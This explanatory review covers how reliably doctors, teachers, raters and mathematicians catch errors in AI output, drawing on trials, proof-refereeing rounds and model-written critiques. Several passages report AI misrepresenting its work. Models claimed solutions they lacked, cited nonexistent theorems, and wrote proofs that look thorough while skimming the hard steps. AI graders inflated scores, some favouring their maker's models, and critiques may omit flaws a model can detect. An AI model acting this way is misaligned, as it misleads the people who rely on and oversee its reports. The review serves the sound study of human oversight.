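Researchers can measure over-reliance with more errors by planting them in the advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes.

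Ashoo reports that doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored 76% and the others scored 90%. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't consult it scored the same in both groups, the 14-point gap came entirely from those who did, and the gap among them was about 20 points.

The score covers diagnostic reasoning as a whole, so it isn't a catch rate. The trial also had no group without AI, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from correct advice helping. The trial does show that doctors trained in AI remained vulnerable to automation bias. Ashoo takes the results to mean that the training made no difference, but the trial can't show this because every doctor had taken the course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026)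 have since run another randomised trial to test whether nudges, small prompts that steer behaviour without restricting choices, reduce the problem.

An earlier experiment with 223 health professionals did measure their accuracy without AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times more likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below that baseline. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold. The article also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

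Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done much better by adopting its answers. A low d', meaning a poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, could explain both mistakes. But the two trials used different doctors, cases and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

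### Copying in live care

A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied an AI's assessments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot at two hospitals in western China. It asked patients about their symptoms before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, about a third of whom didn't use the chatbot. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it.

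Tao and colleagues reasoned that if specialists were copying the AI's reports, notes written with a report would differ from notes written without one. They tried to classify notes by whether the patient had used the chatbot and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in any of the five parts of the notes, including diagnosis and treatment. They call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the AI's content.

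The test could easily miss specialists copying the chatbot's wrong diagnoses. If the chatbot is wrong for 5% of patients and specialists adopt two-thirds of these wrong diagnoses, only about 3% of notes would change, and a classifier looking for a general difference in style or content would probably not detect that. Copying a correct diagnosis would also be undetectable if the specialist would have written the same thing anyway.

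The specialists did pay attention to the chatbot's suggestions, as 63 of the 111 named the preliminary diagnoses among the tool's most valuable features. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's note in 66.7% of cases and conflicted with it in only a few per cent, while the remaining notes were blank. High agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right or that specialists went along with it. To tell which, the researchers would have needed an independent diagnosis for each patient, so that they could look at the cases where the chatbot was wrong. The trial therefore rules out a large change in how specialists wrote their notes but doesn't measure how often they missed the chatbot's errors.

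### What simulations leave out

Most of the randomised evidence on AI and diagnosis comes from written case descriptions, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. Such experiments leave out several conditions of a doctor's work that could raise or lower the miss rate.

Legal responsibility is one difference between simulations and practice. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license doctors, holding the doctor "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". In a simulation, a wrong reply harms nobody and nobody sues. Doctors may read more carefully when a real patient will act on the message. But responsibility doesn't give them more time or knowledge, and Ashoo argues that verifying a complex recommendation can mean repeating most of the work the AI was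 supposed to save.

Doctors in practice often know their patients, unlike doctors reading about invented ones. A doctor who has treated a woman for ten years may see at once that a draft mentions a medicine she stopped taking. This kind of knowledge may partly explain the high catch rate for unsupported statements in the emergency department.

A real medical record contains facts that a short case description leaves out, and a doctor can consult it to settle a doubt. But it may run to hundreds of pages, so the one line that contradicts the draft can be hard to find. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists got everything they needed in a few sentences and some images.

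Doctors probably miss more errors in practice than in simulations because they have less time. The specialists in Tao and colleagues' trial spent an average of 15 seconds on each chatbot report before seeing the patient. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) lists high workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. Errors are also likely to be rarer in practice than in an experiment where a fifth or a quarter of the outputs are wrong, so the prevalence effect would raise the miss rate further.

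Hospitals can measure the miss rate without a simulation, using the method that produced the emergency department figures. Yesil recommends comparing the model's original drafts with the records that doctors sign. Counting edits isn't enough, since doctors in that department edited 83% of the drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations in place. Someone has to recheck a random sample, as with approved code changes, by comparing a few hundred drafts with the patients' records.

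## Teachers checking AI grades

People may accept wrong advice from an AI because the advice is convincing or because an AI gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these causes in an experiment. They showed teachers a wrong mark for a piece of student work, and told some that an AI had given it and others that a colleague had.

### One wrong mark with two labels

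The participants were 1,339 teachers from day schools across Greece, with an average of about 20 years' experience. Each saw one exercise in their own subject, with five answers and a list showing which were correct. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

Goulas and colleagues took the fair mark from the list. In the harsh version of the task, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The computer assigned each teacher at random to one version and one label. The main measure was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

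gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the mark at 5 had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

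When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label (confidence interval about 8% to 36%). This is the difference of 0.30, adjusted for the teachers' county, subject and background, divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. Because the labels were assigned at random, both figures estimate the same effect, and chance differences between the groups could explain why they don't match.

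If every teacher had either left the harsh mark at 5 or raised it to 8, the plain averages would mean that 46% left it when they thought a colleague had given it, and 53% when they thought an AI had. Teachers could choose other marks, so these are not real miss rates, but they show the size of the effect. In either case, many teachers did not fully correct the mark, although they only had to count the correct answers.

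The label made no significant difference to lenient marks, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions when they analysed all the teachers together.

The public part of the trial's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), doesn't mention a fair mark or the split between harsh and lenient marks. It describes a planned sample of 600 teachers and a measure of how close their marks were to the first grader's. For teachers who chose a mark between 5 and 8 in the harsh version, closeness to the first grader's mark and closeness to the fair mark carry the same information, because the distances from 5 and 8 add up to 3.

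A fair mark is also partly a matter of judgement. Taking it from the list assumes that all five answers count equally, but a teacher might reasonably give one of them more weight. The results held when Goulas and colleagues moved the fair mark by a point. But teachers' marks varied widely on a sample exercise in their field before the experiment, with a standard deviation of more than 2 points.

### What a random label isolates

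In most comparisons between AI and human work, the work itself differs. The programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones saw explanations that differed in content, length and mistakes, so if they had accepted more errors from ChatGPT, the reason could have been its style or their opinion of it. In the Greek experiment, the student's work, the suggested mark and the error were the same under both labels, which were assigned at random, so any systematic difference in the teachers' marks can only come from what they believed about the source.

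This can be written as a subtraction. Let G be the gap that teachers would leave if nobody told them who had given the mark, A the change that the AI label makes and H the change that the colleague's label makes. Then:

average gap with AI label = G + A

average gap with colleague's label = G + H

difference = A − H

The quality of the suggested mark affects only G, which cancels out, so the experiment can't measure A alone. Teachers may have deferred to the AI, or they may have felt freer to overrule a colleague than an unnamed grader. The experiment also can't show how often teachers would miss a real AI grader's errors, which depends on how plausible those errors are. Goulas and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the exercises and judged that its typical mistakes resembled theirs, but every teacher saw the same mark, 5 out of 10, without reasons.

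There was also no group without a suggested mark, so we don't know how close to 8 or 2 the teachers would have come on their own. The same researchers registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), that adds such a group. It also includes correct AI suggestions as well as wrong ones, which would make it possible to calculate false alarm rates. The registration reports no results.

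An AI label can also make experts give a result less weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients with possible urinary tract infections, followed by a test result labeled as either an AI's prediction or an ordinary dipstick test. Both were equally accurate, but doctors changed their opinion 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. This doesn't contradict the Greek result, because the Danish study compared AI with a familiar test and the Greek study compared it with a colleague. But it does show that experts don't always defer to something labeled as AI.

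An estimate of AI use can also change how teachers judge the work itself. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers mark the same Chinese essay on online education. The teachers also saw an invented report estimating that AI had written either 7% or 87% of the essay. Those who saw the higher figure gave the essay a lower mark and rated its originality, language and logical structure lower. Suspected AI use is a reason to mark down originality, but it doesn't change the essay's logic. The experiment used only one essay, and its two percentages were far apart, so a detector's more typical figures may have less influence.

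### What teachers thought of the AI

After entering their marks, the Greek teachers rated the supposed grader on ability, fairness, good intentions, responsibility and how understandable its reasoning was. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings to explain the result for harsh marks. They argue that teachers let the mark stand because they saw a strict AI as competent and accountable.

They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates an indirect effect by multiplying how much the AI label changes a rating of the grader by how much the gap increases with that rating. The indirect effect through ability is 0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.30. Through responsibility it is 0.143, nearly half of the total. The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed each rating separately, and teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to do so on others.

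The paper's other results don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both versions of the task, though the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. If the AI label lowers the rating, the first step is negative, and the product can be positive only if the second step is negative too. That would mean teachers who thought the grader more able corrected its harsh mark more, which is the opposite of the explanation. The explanation could still hold if adjusting for the teachers' background reversed the first step, but nothing in the raw ratings suggests this.

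The order of the questions is another problem. Goulas and colleagues asked for the ratings last so that they wouldn't influence the marks. But as the news site Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate its source favorably. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and do not claim that it proves a cause.

The evidence is clearer that teachers' stated opinions of AI were a poor guide to their behaviour. On a scale from −5 to +5, they were neutral on whether AI can grade fairly (an average of 0.03) and slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03). Megalokonomou said in an interview that teachers' distrust "didn't make them more vigilant" (Dolan 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

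The label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or described themselves as good with technology. *AI blind spot*, a Monash University article about the research, says that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because some of the confidence intervals overlap. An effect can be significant in one group but not in another even when the groups don't really differ.

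### Planted errors in scores for teaching videos

The Greek experiment measured how far teachers moved a wrong mark, but not whether they thought it was wrong. *EduPanel*, a study from National Taiwan University, recorded both the raters' opinion of an AI's score and any change they made to their own score.

The AI system watched 12 teaching videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten points, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored every video without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each point, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The raters were told that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered some scores.

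The researchers planted errors in 34 of the 120 AI scores by changing each by at least 2 points. They later dropped 8 of these because the raters had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. Of the 26 errors that remained, 9 made the video's score too high and 17 made it too low.

Raters missed 56% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. These rates give a d' of about 1.1, which means moderate skill, and a criterion of about 0.7, which means a clear lean towards approval. Part of that lean comes from the cut-off, which counted a doubtful agreement score of 3 as a miss. Skill was similar on a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off. When a planted error was compared with a correct score, the planted error had the lower agreement score 77% of the time. A d' of 1.1 predicts about 78%, and guessing would give 50%.

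Raters caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of 2-point errors, 41% of 3-point errors and 55% of 4-point errors.

Raters also did better with undeserved credit (51%) than with missed credit (40%). The Greek teachers' results only partly fit this pattern. They deferred to the AI only when it was harsh, but they ended up further from the fair mark when the suggestion was lenient, under either label. The difference between 51% and 40% is also uncertain, because it compares 9 errors with 17 and the same 12 people judged them all.

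The reference scores are less reliable than an answer key. One researcher set them after reading the raters' scores, their discussion and the AI's comments. The raters' scores agreed only moderately, at 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI score also counted as correct if it was within a point of the reference, so some false alarms may have been reasonable objections.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

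Raters in the video experiment revised only 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Yet they were more than four times as likely to flag the AI's score when it was a planted error as when it was correct. The paper concludes that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own.

Leaving the score alone was often right, because raters had already scored the video before they saw the AI's version and could reject a planted error by keeping their own score. The error could do harm only if it pulled the rater's score towards it. The paper reports a rate of 17% for such changes and describes it as a share of revised scores, which would be about 11 of the 312 scores that raters gave alongside planted errors. However, the figure beside it is a share of all scores, so the 17% may be too. In that case, about four in five revisions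 went the wrong way.

The same reluctance to revise kept raters from benefiting fully from correct AI scores. In a video on meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation, and one admitted not knowing enough to judge it. The AI flagged the error. For scores the researchers hadn't altered, the raters' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. No group judged the videos a second time without the AI, so some of this improvement may have come from the second judging itself. The improvement was also smaller when the researchers used a reference based only on the raters' first scores.

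What happens to an unnoticed error depends on whose answer stands if the reviewer does nothing. A doctor who signs an AI draft without changes sends its mistakes to the patient. When the AI's answer is the default, the share of errors that survive the review is:

1 − (share noticed × share of noticed errors that the reviewer corrects)

If reviewers notice 44% of errors and correct three-quarters of those, 67% of the errors remain. When the reviewer's own earlier answer is the default, an AI error affects the result only if the reviewer changes that answer because of it, so a reviewer who misses the error may still keep the right answer.

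*Keeping an Eye on AI* similarly distinguishes monitoring (detecting a problem) from intervention (stopping or changing what the system does), which also requires authority and resources. The Greek experiment can't show which step failed. Some teachers may not have counted the correct answers, and others may have seen that 5 was wrong but raised the mark only to 6 out of respect for the grader. Goulas and colleagues interpret the label's effect as reluctance to overrule the AI. Asking teachers whether the suggested mark was right, before asking for their own, would have tested this interpretation.

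People can also check AI work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They ran tests and inspected the results but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Counting their tests or edits would have overstated the quality of their oversight.

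A teacher can guard against an AI's influence fairly easily by choosing a grade before seeing the AI's. This is harder for someone reviewing a long argument, who may have to work through the whole problem to form an independent view.

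## Mathematicians checking AI-written proofs

A proof is a chain of steps from known facts to a conclusion, and one false step can invalidate the whole argument. A proof with 100 independent steps, each 99.5% likely to be right, has only about a 61% chance of containing no error. Mathematicians usually have to find the bad step by reading, whereas programmers can run doubtful code. Some of the best-documented cases date from 2026, when mathematicians checked AI answers to research questions with no published solutions.

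### The First Proof questions

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They had already solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026), and they kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. They also put the questions to two public models, Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and each question's author commented on the best answers. Only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were essentially correct.

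OpenAI tried all ten questions with an unreleased model and posted its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist said that he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Six days later the number was down to five, because OpenAI had changed its mind about question 2. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company had thought this answer was likely correct until it read the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

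At least one in six of the answers that OpenAI's staff thought likely to be right was wrong. We can't calculate a miss rate from this, because nobody has counted the wrong answers that the staff recognised as wrong. OpenAI had also taken expert feedback while producing the proofs, and sometimes had the model expand or clarify an argument in response, so the error got through some outside reading before the organisers published their comments.

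Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a system built on Gemini that works on mathematical problems without human help, in FirstProof. Feng, Chervonyi and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that a majority of the experts who assessed its answers judged six of the ten questions solved, but the experts disagreed about question 8. Aletheia produced two proofs for question 7, and only one was valid. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the other as containing a "highly concealed, fatal error". Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that companies' systems had at least partly solved eight of the ten questions by mid-March.

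### Flawed steps in plain terms

Question 8 asked whether a surface made of flat pieces in four-dimensional space, with four pieces meeting at every corner, can always be smoothed without breaking a certain geometric rule. One AI answer correctly smoothed the surface near each corner, then tried to smooth it along each edge. To keep the two steps from interfering, it claimed that the regions around the corners and the regions around the edges can be chosen so that they do not overlap. But every edge ends at a corner, so a region that covers a whole edge must overlap the regions around its ends.

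Mohammed Abouzaid, who set the question, writes that he knew the proof had to have a gap before he found it, because the answer never discussed whether the choices made at corners and edges were compatible. He found the faulty sentence only after reading carefully. He adds that long calculations could repair the proof. A flawed proof can therefore have a true conclusion, and a rater who checks only the conclusion will miss the flaw.

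Several other authors also saw that an approach had to fail before they identified the bad line. For question 2, Paul Nelson found that ChatGPT's plan required a certain quantity to stay constant, but it usually varies even in the simplest case of the problem. He then looked for the first place where the answer claimed something too strong. For question 7, Shmuel Weinberger pointed to a known example that has all the properties the AI proofs used but contradicts their conclusion, so no proof based on those properties alone can work. He also found a false lemma, which implied that a certain kind of movement must leave at least one point fixed. Sliding an infinite line along its length meets the lemma's condition but moves every point.

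These shortcuts depend on knowing the subject. A reader without the relevant example would have to check each line, and most lines in such a proof are correct.

Knowledge of a field also prevents false alarms. Specialists working on question 7 assume by convention that the objects involved have a property called linearity, although not all such objects do. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes an AI checker that was likely to report this unstated assumption as an error and miss the real error. The researchers therefore stated the convention and removed a second proof that depended on the flawed one before testing the checker on the text.

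### Olympiad proofs in 2025

A year earlier, AI proofs were much worse, and experts had less trouble rejecting them. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release and added five more after the initial grading. The graders were four experts who had been on national olympiad teams or had reached the final stage of selection. After a practice round on older problems, two of them graded each answer independently.

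An answer could earn up to 7 points. The competition doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the researchers wrote their own from solutions they had checked. One problem asked for a proof that, for large odd n, the digits of a power of n in a certain number system all exceed a given value. A model earned 1 point for a formula that gives each digit, 3 for rewriting the formula in a usable form, 2 for showing that the digits are large enough and 1 for the final step. The graders also gave points for valid approaches that weren't in the scheme. Petrov and colleagues don't report how often the two graders agreed in their main results, so we can't tell from the double grading how reliable one expert is.

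The best model scored 12.6 out of 42, or 30%, and most scored less than 5%. The graders classified the first wrong or badly explained step in each answer. Faulty logic was the most common problem. For example, Claude 3.7 once showed that a claim held for one item in a list and then treated it as proved for every item. Models also assumed things they hadn't proved, called crucial steps "trivial", committed to a strategy that couldn't work, or made mistakes in calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that the researchers could not find. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it.

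Petrov and colleagues then asked three models to grade the same answers, and gave them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave scores up to 22 times as high as the experts' scores. The ratio is this large because the experts' scores were close to zero. On average, o3-mini gave its own answers 19.5 points out of 42, and the experts gave them 0.9. Across the answers from all eleven models, the average score was 4.6 from the experts, 9.4 from OpenAI's o4-mini, 17.5 from Claude 3.7 and 18.7 from o3-mini.

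Petrov and colleagues describe o4-mini as much closer to the human graders, but it still gave about twice as many points. It overrated the four models from OpenAI, which also made o4-mini, by an average of 8.5 points and the other seven by 2.8.

These scores are out of date. In July 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a gold-medal result. InfoQ (2026) reports that Aletheia scored about 91.9% on a collection of olympiad-style proof problems. As models improve, graders see fewer proofs that are obviously wrong and more that need a close reading.

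### Referees for research proofs

In June 2026, the First Proof organisers held a second round modelled on how mathematics journals review papers. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems on ten new research questions and got 39 answers. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade them, without knowing which system had written which answer. At least two specialists read each one. Each referee usually graded three or four answers to a single question, which allowed roughly half a day per answer, compared with about two minutes per judgement for the programmers and lawyers in earlier experiments.

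The referees put each answer into one of four categories, and the editors then settled on a single verdict.

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

The organisers counted the top two categories as a pass. An answer with a mathematical error could still pass if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. Whether a gap was serious therefore depended on how easy the referees thought it was to fill. On question 8, the referees debated whether to reject an answer that relied on a supposedly known fact. One of the answer's citations proved only a special case, and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

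ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to question 5, on whether a certain random process can have more than one stable long-run distribution, contained a small but fatal error. The argument needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the theorem it cited guarantees this only from almost every starting point, and the exceptions matter. The answer itself identified this property as the key point. All three referees recommended rejection, and the organisers remark that the error would be hard for a non-expert to find.

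On question 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that would have settled the problem immediately, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the question. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. The referees also complained that AI answers often explained routine steps in detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. This makes a proof look thorough while giving readers the least text to check where errors are most likely.

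One way to test for this style effect is to tell graders to ignore style. *RMA* (2026), about an AI system for research mathematics, describes a separate regrading of answers to the February questions. At least three experts graded each question without knowing the source of the answers, and they were told to disregard writing style and length.

Neither round of First Proof gives a miss rate, because the errors were natural ones and the only record of them is what the mathematicians who checked the answers found. The published referee reports could support a rough estimate. Suppose one referee finds a errors in a set of proofs, another finds b, and they have m in common. The second referee has caught m of the first one's a errors, a catch rate of m/a. If that rate also applies to the errors that the first referee missed, then:

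total number of errors = b ÷ (m/a) = a × b / m

With 12 errors found by one referee, 10 by the other and 8 by both, the estimated total is 15. Together they found 14, which leaves an estimated 1 unfound. The first referee's catch rate is 12/15, or 80%, and the second's is 10/15, or 67%. But the formula assumes that the referees miss errors independently. Both are likely to miss an obscure error, so the true total would probably be higher. Referees in June could also ask each other questions, which makes their reports less independent.

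Planting errors in proofs that specialists have already checked would avoid the problem, but nobody did this in the cases described here.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, that claim results on 372 groups of related problems, some of them famous open questions. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but reportedly did not endorse the findings.

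Many of the manuscripts include a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have such a proof. If that share applies to the 372 groups, more than 200 of them rely on proofs that no computer has checked. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

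The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on the news site Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. An internal audit would show that OpenAI was still finding errors by its own methods after publishing, while discovery by outsiders would show that its checks had missed an error that other people could see quickly.

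The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the share with problems could be higher, since one day is far too short to read them all. In June, 30 referees needed two days to check 39 answers of at most 12 pages each, or about one and a half days of expert time per answer. At that pace, checking all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert work, and more if the proofs are longer. The June referees also had a human solution to compare the answers with, which referees of these manuscripts would not have.

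Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which called one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". The result may still be correct, because an AI checker can raise false alarms and the model that wrote the manuscripts may be much stronger.

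### What a Lean check guarantees

To check a proof in Lean, a person or an AI system first writes a version of the claim in Lean's language, called the formal statement, and then writes a proof in the same language. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules, the definitions and results already proved, however confident or well organised the argument sounds. A step that depends on a wrong sign will therefore not pass, and a person can trust a complete, accepted proof without reading it.

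But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, as *Turing Agent* (2026) points out in its review of methods for evaluating proofs. Someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Question 2 in the first round of First Proof shows how a claim can change in translation. It asked whether a single object works for every case of a certain kind. Some AI answers instead gave a different object for each case, which is much easier and already well known. This is like having a separate key for each lock in a building instead of one key that opens them all. In a formal statement, the two versions can differ only in the order of two phrases, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the easier one without warning.

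Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different. A formal statement can also include contradictory assumptions. Any conclusion follows from them, so the proof is valid but worthless.

Software can help with part of this judgement. *Turing Agent* describes a method that takes a new formal statement and a trusted one, and tries to prove each from the other. If both proofs succeed, the statements are equivalent. If either attempt fails, the new statement may be wrong, or the search may have missed a proof. For a new result, someone first has to write and check the trusted statement.

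Comparing statements takes much less reading than checking a proof, but it still requires an expert. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had AI agents translate a well-known theorem by Alexander Grothendieck and its proof into Lean, with some human direction. The first version contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean, but an expert reviewer found serious problems in its definitions and in how general the theorem was. The agents then revised the work, and an expert reviewed it again. The agents handled computer-checkable corrections well but remained weak at choosing definitions.

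## Model-written critiques of summaries and code

When software can't check an answer, a person has to read it to find the errors. A language model can do part of the search by writing a critique, a list of possible errors that the reader confirms or rejects. This helps if confirming an error is easier than finding it. A programmer might read a program several times without noticing that it converts a number to base 8 instead of base 16, but would see the mistake at once if someone pointed to the line. OpenAI researchers tested the idea on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024.

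### More flaws found in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. OpenAI's contractors wrote the training examples for both tasks and then acted as raters. They saw a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a summary, and listed as many different flaws as they could find, with no time limit. In half the cases they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit.

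The model wrote some of the summaries, and a contractor wrote the rest, some honestly and some to mislead readers. Each misleading summary contained a planted flaw meant to be hard to detect.

Raters reported about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques, whatever kind of summary they read, and took about as long as they did without them.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
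| Model-written summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Raters who see eight suggested flaws may adopt some that are wrong, so a longer list of flaws is weak evidence that they are catching more real ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who had planted the flaws whether the raters had found them, and whether the raters' criticisms were valid. The miss rate for planted flaws fell from 73% without the suggestions to 55% with them. Each rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point drop is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, more than chance would usually produce.

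The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, so false ones increased along with true ones. The figures imply that raters reported about 0.23 invalid flaws per summary on their own and 0.39 with the critiques. Minor flaws increased the most, but raters also found a larger number of serious ones.

Raters were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so the critiques may partly have made up for skipped reading. Checking a summary is also fairly easy, taking raters up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to harder tasks.

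### Flaws a model detects but doesn't name

A critique can only help with flaws it mentions. To test whether models mention all the flaws they can detect, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries. In the first, the model estimated the probability that each summary had a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw.

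Raters then compared the chosen summary with one picked at random from the same two. Even a perfect method would have a win rate of only 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same summary, which counts as half a win.

Choosing by the model's estimate gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues take this as a sign that models' critiques leave out relevant knowledge. If so, a rater who relies on critiques will miss some errors that the model could have flagged. But the estimate may also draw on clues other than flaws, such as a writing style typical of a careless contractor. On two artificial tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering reading questions, the critiques did better than the estimate, perhaps partly because a program with access to the right answers rejected invalid critiques, while the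 estimate had no such check.

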